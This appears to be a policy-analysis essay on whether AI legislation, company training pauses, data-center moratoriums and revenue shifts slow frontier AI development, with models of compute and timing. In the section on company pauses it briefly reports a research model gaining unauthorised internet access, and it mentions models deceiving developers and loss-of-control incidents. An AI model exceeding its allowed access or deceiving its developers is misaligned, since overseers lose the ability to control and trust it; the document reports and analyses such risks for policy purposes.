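Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks covering internal use, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office also promised federal auditing and whistleblower standards. The draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn the minimum protection states now offer into a federal maximum.

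The two representatives and four colleagues then developed part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September, the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a much stronger bill than the state laws. Its main duties would apply to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and taken in more than $50 million. This is closer to the company-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan favor, and it would cover a big laboratory with few customers. Stealing a model or losing control of one would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

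The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a federally licensed inspector, who would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate, including for internal use. "Adequate" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves the inspector a great deal of discretion. An inspector who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

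The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, its deployment or its internal use:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. If the Secretary finds in writing that the risk is imminent, a final order can follow. It lasts up to 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.
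4. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order normally stays in force during the case.

Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs.

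How much time could such an order buy? Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, keeps the earlier model's 18-month period and its growth in chips, which doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability every 12 months. If all capability research stops for $d$ months, starting $t$ months into that period, the same equations imply a new length of

$$L = 12\log_2\!\left(2^{1.5} + 2^{t/12}\left(2^{d/12}-1\right)\right) \text{ months.}$$

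A provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, about four and a half months. At the start of the period, a stop of that length would add about 1.7 months, because the developer would resume with more chips and catch up. A year into the period, it would add a little over three months. These estimates are probably too high for one order, since it would suspend a particular model and might let the developer continue research with others. They also don't account for rival companies, which could keep working.

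The bill is also poorly suited to deliberately pacing AI development. The danger would have to be "present or impending", so the Secretary couldn't suspend a model merely because research was speeding up too much. The emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, even if research automation made dangerous models cheaper to train.

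The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it, so many product rules would stay with the states while the main frontier duties moved to the federal government.

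The Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were in talks on a separate bill, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would require developers to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, let the government block the release of unsafe ones, and override state AI laws. By mid-September the senators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. If that power covered only releases, a developer could still use a blocked model for its own research.

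### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Companies can stop their own training without any of these powers. Axios reported that on August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that since then, frontier training has had no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff.

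SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report this incident. Unless someone was hurt, a report would be required only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI would probably have had a harder time arguing that it had nothing to report under the FRONTIER Act, since any loss of control would count.

On November 30, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

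In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. Gan's equations make this estimate plausible, although it seems surprisingly low. Even if Anthropic stopped all capability research for six weeks at the start of the 18-month period, it would reach the end only about 15 days late. Anthropic is instead holding back one training run, and its researchers can use the time to find better methods for that run.

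The 14-day wait affects research automation more directly, since researchers have to keep using the older model for two more weeks. In Gan's scenario, the most capable AI at the end of the period does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start, given the same chips. A fixed wait would therefore slow research only slightly early on, and more as successive models improved faster.

Amodei wants to require a longer version of this wait. His November plan for legislation includes a delay of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. It would also require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let the leading companies write the rules for their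 own benefit (Axios, December 2026). That worry is fair because Anthropic is one of the largest developers, although mandatory waits would presumably slow it too.

How a company uses a delay may matter more than the delay itself. According to Gan, Amodei argues for spending the extra time on safety research. In Gan's scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without changing when any capability arrives. The 75 percent figure is assumed, not estimated, so the size of the reduction is also uncertain. Still, none of the state laws requires a developer to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety.

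### Where the pressure came from

These measures are effects of the backlash only if public anger helped produce them. For SB 53, expert advice is the better-documented cause. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and then convened a group of experts on frontier models to work out a policy. Legislators later cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the duty to publish assessments of internal use, changes that are hard to explain as concessions to an angry public.

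New York's law became weaker in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version replaced the prohibition with duties close to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that it also has lower fines than the original proposal and omits the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

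OpenAI and Anthropic both approved of the Illinois bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. Public opinion probably helped the bill, since legislators risked little by voting for safety standards that most Americans want. But there is better evidence that voters would tolerate the law than that they caused it, and the companies' approval may have mattered just as much.

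Consumer products more plausibly influenced the rules in Europe. The Commission's original 2021 proposal included no duties for general-purpose models. Negotiators began discussing these models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they worked out the duties for the most capable ones afterwards, when AI had become a subject of everyday conversation. Public alarm and expert warnings both grew in those months, so their effects are hard to separate.

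The companies' pauses had more immediate causes. OpenAI's September pause followed a security incident. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted Anthropic's, but there had been pressure from inside the industry. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. The public's wish for slower development may have made these statements easier to make, but nobody has shown that it led to either pause.

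The government's own interests are most visible in Washington. The Obernolte-Trahan draft appeared days after President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and Trahan listed national security first among the threats it addressed, ahead of safety and jobs. Public pressure focused mainly on the preemption clause. Carson's group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, and the bill that followed in July explicitly protected state laws on children and consumers. The June draft had already spared laws on the use of AI, so the advertisements may have changed little. In the Senate, concern about children delayed work on frontier models. Stan reports that Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation, planned for before the August recess, to concentrate on child safety.

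## Opposition to data centers

Frontier training depends on data centers, which many people oppose because of power bills, water use and land use. When opponents block one, developers lose compute, whatever the opponents' reason. This makes the opposition the strongest counterexample to premise 4, which holds that public anger doesn't slow frontier work indirectly. Opponents have won nearly every local vote, but so far they have delayed only a small part of what companies are building.

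### Local votes and bans

Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the first referendum against data centers in April 2026, by roughly two to one. The measure restricts future data centers in the city, which already had a large project backed by President Trump (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers permanently. The developer of one project there withdrew it (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

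On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures, and the side opposing data center development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 proposals to restrict data centers and rejected 13 in favor of them, according to the final count in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Early returns suggested about two dozen wins, but that number covered only the proposed restrictions.

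Of the 40 results, half were full bans, partial bans or six-month moratoriums, most of them in Ohio, and nine were non-binding votes. In Grove City, Ohio, developers may still build, but voters must approve any project that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day.

McCauley (2026) reports in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that opponents had won 46 of the 47 votes held that year by mid-November, with four more scheduled for December. Two of those four were in Clarksville, Arkansas, and concerned up to $55 billion in bonds for data center projects. Residents had forced each Clarksville vote with a petition of 425 signatures.

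City and county governments have imposed many more moratoriums without a referendum. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* describes an audit of these moratoriums by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can draw, and a site with a million AI chips needs roughly one gigawatt (GW). In October 2026, the areas under local moratoriums contained about 21 GW of planned data centers. SemiAnalysis expected delays at three projects totaling 2.3 GW. By comparison, 38 GW was due to open in the United States in 2027.

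The moratoriums had so little effect because planned projects were usually outside the area covered, already had their building permits, or didn't need their next approval until after the pause expired. The true effect is probably somewhat larger than 2.3 GW, because an audit of planned projects can't count those that developers gave up or never proposed.

### Statewide pauses

States have more power than towns to stop data centers, because they control environmental permits and often access to the electricity grid. Several governments have tried to stop construction, but many new state laws instead require data centers to cover the costs they create. Oklahoma, for example, now requires electric companies to charge large customers for the costs of serving them, including costs that remain if a customer leaves, according to Brennen.

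| Government | Action in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Bill for a national moratorium on new data centers | Not enacted |
| Maine | Moratorium passed by the legislature | Vetoed |
| New York | One-year pause on permits for data centers over 50 megawatts | In force since July |
| Oregon | Freeze on state land, later extended to air and water-discharge permits | Due to last until July 2027 |
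| Texas | Pause on grid connections from August and on environmental permits from September | Permits resumed in November |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed the national moratorium. Their proposal is unusual because Sanders justified it partly by the risk AI poses to human survival, as well as its effects on jobs and political power. State officials have mostly talked about electricity and water.

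New York's legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data center permits in June (Dalban (2026), *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a similar pause, the first in any state according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*. Her order applies only to data centers that had not yet received construction permits, and it exempts hospitals, research centers and educational institutions (Hughes (2026), *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The legislature's bill, which would also require developers to get at least a third of their energy from renewable sources, was still awaiting her decision in September.

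#### Texas

Texas matters a great deal to AI companies. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed a 20-year tax exemption for large data centers in 2015, and in November 2025 he called the state the "epicenter of AI development". By the summer of 2026, rural communities were fighting the projects and Abbott was running for reelection. On August 3 he ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the grid. ERCOT, the grid operator, then delayed its review of connection requests totaling an estimated 474 GW (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is several times what the whole country is expected to build in a year, so most of the requested projects will probably never be built. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the order could delay about 300 large projects but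 left out many others.

On September 21 Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audits were complete (Cobler (2026), in *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). Some construction permits still got through an automated filing system, and the agency later suspended 17 of them.

Abbott lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would lift the pause as soon as the election was over. The permit freeze in the country's largest market lasted eight weeks. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the agency was issuing permits again by November 16, although ERCOT's findings weren't due until December 10. One of the first approvals was for a 35-turbine gas-fired power plant that will serve SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center.

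Hinojosa promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature protects residents. She takes office on January 19, 2027, and can replace Abbott's orders on her first day, so developers have about nine weeks between the end of one freeze and the earliest start of another. The legislature sits until May 31, and its new laws would generally take effect on September 1. Since winning, Hinojosa has tried to reassure businesses. She told CNN that she doesn't hate data centers but objects to "the way they are taking advantage of Texas". Her moratorium could be shorter or narrower than the one she campaigned on.

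### How much capacity could be late

The largest published estimate is in *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026), which reported the morning after the election that nearly two-thirds of the data center capacity due in 2028 could face delays. It also put Texas's share of new US capacity that year at 41 percent, citing SemiAnalysis.

Both percentages are probably shares of the capacity planned in 13 states, not in the whole country. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), a SemiAnalysis forecast published two days before the election, projects that the United States will add 62.2 GW in 2028, including 43.5 GW in the 13 states it concentrates on. Forty-one percent of 43.5 GW is about 18 GW, or 29 percent of the national total, which fits the forecast's figure of "close to 30%" for Texas. Two-thirds of 43.5 GW is 29 GW,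 which is close to the roughly 30 GW the forecast attributes to states where at least one candidate for governor wanted a pause. Those states' share of the national total is therefore just under half, rather than nearly two-thirds.

Even that figure is an upper bound, because it includes every project in those states, whether or not the project still needs a permit, and assumes that the candidate who wanted a pause would win each race. If the less restrictive candidate had won every race, the figure would have been 5.7 GW. The actual result is closer to the upper bound because Hinojosa won Texas. Keisha Lance Bottoms, who campaigned for a statewide pause, also won in Georgia.

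The election came too late to affect most of the data centers due in 2027. Companies had already started building about three-quarters of the 33.8 GW that Barkin and colleagues expect that year in the top 20 states. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies 40 campuses totaling more than 24 GW. Most of them are more than half finished and have cooling and electrical equipment in place. Most projects planned for 2028 have not begun construction, so a new governor has a much better chance of delaying them.

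### From missing buildings to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides a simple way to estimate how long a compute shortfall would delay AI progress. The paper measures progress by the *time horizon* used by METR, an organization that tests AI models. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

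Let $Y$ be the time horizon, $C$ the compute used for training, $E$ the compute used for experiments and $A$ the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute, so

$$Y = F(AC).$$

Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and new ideas may become harder to find as algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

If experimental compute keeps growing steadily, algorithms settle into a growth rate of $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$. Research compute (training and experiments together) and the time horizon both grew at steady rates over these years. The model can reproduce this pattern only if the horizon responds to compute in a constant proportion $\gamma$. The growth rate of the horizon, $g_Y$, is then proportional to that of research compute, $g_R$:

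$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g_R.$$

With the paper's values of about 0.45 for $\gamma$ and 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, doubling research compute eventually makes the time horizon about 85 percent longer. The paper tested one part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, though the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is limited, but a flattening line would make compute slowdowns more harmful to progress.

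#### A year at half speed

Suppose research compute usually doubles twice a year. If its growth rate halves for a year, it doubles only once, and the time horizon grows only as much as it normally would in six months. If compute then returns to its usual growth rate, AI reaches every later milestone six months late. Adding the number of researchers to the model as a separate input shortens the delay only slightly, to 5.4 months, because halving compute growth then slows progress by about 45 percent.

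A great many data centers would have to be missing to cause this. To quadruple its compute, a developer with one unit has to add three. It would have to lose two of the three to end the year with only double. More generally, if a fraction $f$ of the additions is missing at the end of the year, AI is behind schedule by

$$12\left[1-\log_4\bigl(1+3(1-f)\bigr)\right] \text{ months.}$$

The table applies this formula to the estimates above, assuming that a developer gets all its new compute from new American data centers and loses the same share of them as the country does.

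| What is delayed | Share of new capacity missing | AI is behind by |
|---|---|---|
| The 2.3 GW under local moratoriums, out of 38 GW | 6% | 12 days |
| Texas projects due in 2028, by a freeze from January 19 to May 31 | 10% | 3 weeks |
| All of Texas's 2028 projects, by a full year | 29% | 2 months |
| The 30 GW in states with a candidate who wanted a pause, by a full year | 48% | 4 months |
| Two-thirds of all new US capacity, by a full year | 67% | 6 months |

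These numbers are more likely too high than too low, because developers also add compute by putting better chips into existing buildings, which a freeze on new permits doesn't prevent. The delay is temporary if the late data centers eventually open and compute returns to its earlier path. AI development would stay behind only if the opposition reduced how much companies build or slowed every later project as well.

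#### The effect on the alignment window

If compute growth halves for a year before the alignment window opens, the window starts and ends six months later than it otherwise would, and its length stays the same. If the slow year falls inside the window, only its end is delayed, so the window becomes six months longer.

A lasting slowdown in compute growth has a larger effect because it delays later milestones more. Whitfill and colleagues combined their model with OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI that succeeds at week-long tasks half the time arrives about two years later than it would on the old trend, and AI that does the same for month-long tasks arrives about four years later. The slowdown in these projections is financial and not a result of protest, but a permanent limit on data center construction would have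 the same kind of effect.

However, the model is least reliable during the alignment window, the period that matters most. It treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, so it excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so effectively that progress accelerates without additional chips. The paper states that its forecasts apply only until such a process begins. Inside the window, AI could presumably help with capability research as well as safety research. If automated research can make up for missing chips, a slow year inside the window would add less than six months. The six-month result is therefore most trustworthy before the window opens, when a delay would not change the window's length.

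### What could offset the delay

A moratorium of a few months would slow progress less than the proportional rule suggests. Existing data centers would keep running, and in the equation behind the rule, a developer with a fixed number of chips still runs experiments and finds better algorithms, though at a declining rate. The rule's implication that progress would stop if research compute stopped growing applies only in the long run.

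Developers can also give training a larger share of their computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that this would let frontier developers keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly. If training uses a tenth of research compute and a developer doubles that share by running fewer experiments, a rough estimate using Whitfill and colleagues' values is that the time horizon becomes about 30 percent longer, equal to a little under three months of progress at the old pace. That would more than offset the effect of a year's delay to all of Texas's 2028 projects, but the developer couldn't keep repeating it, because each doubling takes a bigger share of the remaining experiments. Using chips that now serve customers would avoid cutting experiments but reduce revenue.

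Companies can also move construction to another state or country. Bruce Blakeman, who ran against Hochul, opposed a moratorium because it would make New York less competitive with other states. SemiAnalysis expects about 50 GW to open worldwide in 2027, and roughly a quarter of new capacity is already outside the United States. But a data center usually takes one to two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and a large power plant takes two or three. A company that lost a Texas permit in early 2027 would struggle to open a replacement abroad in 2028, though it might manage to expand a campus it already has in another state. Waiting out a short freeze is usually faster than moving, so moving is a better response to a permanent ban.

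Foreign developers can build data centers without permits from Texas or other American states. The window ends when any developer builds AI capable of catastrophe, so slowing American companies can postpone the end by no more than their lead over foreign competitors. If the nearest competitor is four months behind, a six-month delay in the United States postpones the end by at most four months. It would also leave American developers without a lead they could have used for safety work. A moratorium could still be useful under these conditions, but only for a limited time or if other countries adopted something similar.

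Data centers may also stop being the scarcest input. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028. If companies can't get enough chips to fill the buildings they have, delaying another building reduces their compute little or not at all. If buildings remain scarcer than chips, manufacturers could keep making chips during a freeze, and developers could install them quickly once construction caught up. Progress would then speed up after the freeze, perhaps in the middle of the alignment window.

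### Whether the argument survives

Opposition to data centers doesn't contradict a claim strictly about consumer products, because a data center isn't a consumer product. A permit freeze applies whether the building would run a companion chatbot, train a frontier model or store photographs. Anger about electricity bills could have a large effect on frontier training even if anger about hiring software or deepfakes had none.

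But the five premises are about public anger in general, and premise 4 explicitly includes compute. Residents who oppose a data center over its effect on their bills are reacting to a harm in their own lives, as premise 1 predicts, and governments have responded with rules, as premise 2 predicts. These rules can slow frontier training without mentioning it. The broad argument therefore holds only if the delays are too small or too badly timed to matter.

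That claim is still defensible at the end of 2026. No published estimate shows that blocked data centers have delayed any frontier model, let alone lengthened the alignment window. Opponents have probably held up a few projects, and the most important freeze ended after eight weeks. The claim would be much harder to defend if a Texas moratorium lasted through most of 2027 and other large states followed with similar ones, particularly if the window includes 2028.

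Developers may be able to prevent that by paying to meet local demands. Of the 20 candidates for governor that Barkin and colleagues reviewed, 11 wanted conditions on construction instead of a pause. A company can meet most of these conditions by funding grid upgrades, using less water or negotiating with the town, and some developers already offer credits on household electricity bills. Hinojosa's demands include proof that households won't pay more for power or water, an end to subsidies and the use of licensed union labor. These would make a data center in Texas more expensive, but a company that met them could still build it and train any model there.

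## Effects through revenue and freed compute

Rules on hiring software, deepfakes and chatbots can change how much compute goes into research, even though they don't limit how many chips a developer may own. A rule that drives customers away reduces the money available for future chips, which would slow frontier work. It also frees some of the chips that were serving those customers, and using them for research would speed up frontier work. If releasing a model becomes burdensome enough, the developer may also keep it for internal use, where outsiders can't see what it is doing. For product rules, premise 4 is right if the loss of revenue slows frontier work only a little or the other effects offset it.

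### Who pays for frontier models

OpenAI depends on consumers much more than Anthropic does. According to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), OpenAI was on track in August to earn more than half its revenue from businesses by the end of the year, which would leave a little under half from consumers.

Anthropic filed to go public in October, and Sacra's *Anthropic* summarizes the figures in its amended filing. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 percent of revenue came from usage charges and 21 percent from subscriptions. Subscriptions include business accounts, so consumers probably provide less than 21 percent. Customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year provided 74 percent of that year's revenue.

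| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, November 2026 | About $70 billion | About $81 billion |
| Revenue from businesses | Due to pass half by the end of 2026 | Probably about 80% or more |
| Compute spending on research and development | About 75% in 2024, about 50% in 2025 | About 60% in 2025 |
| Compute spending on paying customers | Not published | At most 38% in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026 |

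The revenue totals come from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and the compute shares come from Gan, who collected them from Epoch AI's estimates and Anthropic's filing. The rest of Anthropic's compute spending, at least 73 percent in early 2026, covers research, model development, internal use and serving people who use Claude for free.

Companion-chatbot laws therefore threaten OpenAI's revenue more than Anthropic's. A rule that discouraged businesses from using AI would affect both companies.

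### Lost sales

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that use-based rules can burden developers as much as rules on models do, and often more. Suppose a bank wants to use a frontier model to screen loan applications. It may have to pay for an impact assessment, notify applicants and employ people to review the model's decisions. Thousands of other businesses face similar costs, and some decide not to buy. The developer loses those sales even if the law places no duty on it, and lower expected sales make it harder to justify the next data center.

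The cost of complying with state AI laws could plausibly reduce sales, but the effect is probably weak at present. Colorado replaced the most demanding of these laws before it took effect. Much of Anthropic's business is software development, which the rules on hiring, deepfakes and companion chatbots don't cover. Nobody seems to have measured how many sales have been lost to compliance costs.

Even a noticeable loss of revenue would be small compared with the companies' growth. Anthropic estimates that customers who break its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Sacra reports. Dropping all of them would have cost about $2 billion. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion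 in late August. At that pace, a permanent 10 percent loss of revenue would set the two companies back about three weeks.

Lost revenue would not reduce compute immediately. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the $69.8 billion it had committed to spend on purchases and leases over the next 12 months. It could lose many customers and still pay for the compute it had ordered for the following year.

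The position is riskier over a longer period. Anthropic's commitments total about $895 billion, half of it due before 2031. These payments are fixed, while customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If sales stopped growing, the company would have to raise more money from investors or order less compute for later years.

Investors' expectations may therefore matter more than current sales. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to capefearadvisors's *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so investors were paying for much of its compute. A backlash that made them doubt future revenue could slow OpenAI's growth long before it lost many customers. Investors have less influence over how a company uses the compute it already has. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the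 co-founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters and a trust can elect a majority of the board, so outside shareholders could sell their shares but couldn't vote to move chips out of research.

### Compute that customers leave behind

In the filing, as quoted by Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. The company also has a strong reason to put spare chips into research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

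However, other customers would probably use much of the compute that one customer gives up. Anthropic states that demand has historically exceeded its capacity, so if teenagers stopped using a chatbot, business customers might use the freed compute before researchers could. Anthropic could also stop buying extra capacity. It attributed a fall in its third-quarter profit margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, which it could presumably let expire if demand dropped.

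Developers may also be unable to switch some chips from serving customers to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives this caution about the hardware that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. A developer with chips it can't use might rent them out. SpaceX already rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Compute freed when one company loses customers could therefore be used for another company's research.

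The effect on compute also depends on whether the lost users were paying. Anthropic earned about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent about $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. If at most 27 percent of that spending served paying customers, they brought in more than $6 for every $1 of compute they used. Losing them would free some compute, but the company would eventually lose far more because it would have less revenue to buy it with. Free users also use compute but bring in little or no money. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, most of whom don't pay, so a child-safety law that reduced free use could leave OpenAI with more compute for research and nearly the same revenue.

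### Three cases in Gan's model

Gan's model combines the loss of compute and its move into research in one equation. Capability $F$ runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at AI that outdoes top experts, and it advances at the pace

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $K$ is the developer's total compute, $x$ is the share of it used for capability research, and $\phi(F)$ is the productivity of research done with a model of capability $F$. Lost revenue lowers $K$ and freed compute raises $x$. In the baseline, $\varepsilon = 1/2$, and 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 45 percent to serving customers and 5 percent to safety research. As before, compute quadruples every year and the period lasts 18 months.

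Dividing both sides by $\phi(F)$ and adding up over time gives the length of the period. The left side then depends only on the capability reached, so the developer always has to accumulate the same total of $\sqrt{xK}$, however quickly it does so. If research compute is $r$ times its baseline level throughout, the period lasts

$$L = 12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{2^{1.5}-1}{\sqrt{r}}\right)\text{ months.}$$

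Raising $x$ from 0.50 to 0.60 makes $r = 1.2$, and the formula gives 17.0 months. Cutting $K$ by 10 percent makes $r = 0.9$ and gives 18.6 months.

The effect of a freeze on compute growth has to be calculated in two steps because $r$ changes over time. On the formula's scale, the developer has to accumulate $2^{1.5}-1 = 1.83$. Six months without growth contribute $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 = 0.35$, which leaves 1.48. If growth then resumes at its usual rate from the starting level, accumulating the rest takes $12\log_2(2.48) = 15.7$ months, for a total of 21.7 months.

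| Change, starting when the period opens | Length in months | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | – |
| Research share rises from 50% to 60%, using compute freed from customers | 17.0 | –1.0 |
| Total compute is 10% smaller throughout | 18.6 | +0.6 |
| Total compute doesn't grow for the first six months | 21.7 | +3.7 |
| The same freeze, but compute then catches up at once | 18.4 | +0.4 |

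These illustrations rest on an assumed calibration and are not forecasts, but they suggest that freed compute can easily outweigh lost revenue. If total compute were 10 percent smaller but the research share rose to 60 percent, the period would last 17.6 months, still shorter than the baseline.

Freeing ten percentage points of compute would take a large loss of business, though, because it equals 22 percent of the compute that serves customers in Gan's baseline. Anthropic's paying customers account for a smaller share, so losing 22 percent of their use would shorten the period by only about two weeks, even if every freed chip went to capability research.

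The freeze has a much larger effect, mostly because growth resumes from a lower level, leaving the developer with half its baseline compute for the rest of the period. If the missing chips arrive as soon as the freeze ends, the developer loses only 0.4 months. A chatbot law is unlikely to stop a company from adding any chips for half a year, particularly chips it has already ordered, but a collapse in investment or a wide ban on data centers could.

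#### When the effects arrive

A developer can reassign idle chips within days or weeks, but lost revenue reduces compute only when existing orders run out. Suppose customers leave as the window opens, the research share of compute rises to 60 percent immediately, and lost revenue starts to reduce total compute a year later. Total compute would have to stay about 35 percent below its baseline for the remaining six months of the window to cancel the month the developer gained. A 22 percent drop in customer use would probably not cause a shortage that large.

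A backlash that reduced revenue years earlier wouldn't help much either. If compute had been 10 percent below its usual path all along, the window would open and end about 0.9 months later, based on extending Gan's equation backward in time, and would still last 18 months. A 10 percent shortage lengthens the window only if it begins close to the opening date, as in the table, and it then adds about 18 days.

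Premise 4 therefore holds up fairly well for product rules. These rules would lengthen the window by months only if they badly damaged investment at roughly the right time.

#### What the calibration assumes

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) takes the 18-month baseline from the AI Futures Project but explicitly assumes the research share, the growth of compute and the value of $\varepsilon$. The assumed tenfold rise in research productivity doesn't affect the three cases once the baseline is fixed at 18 months.

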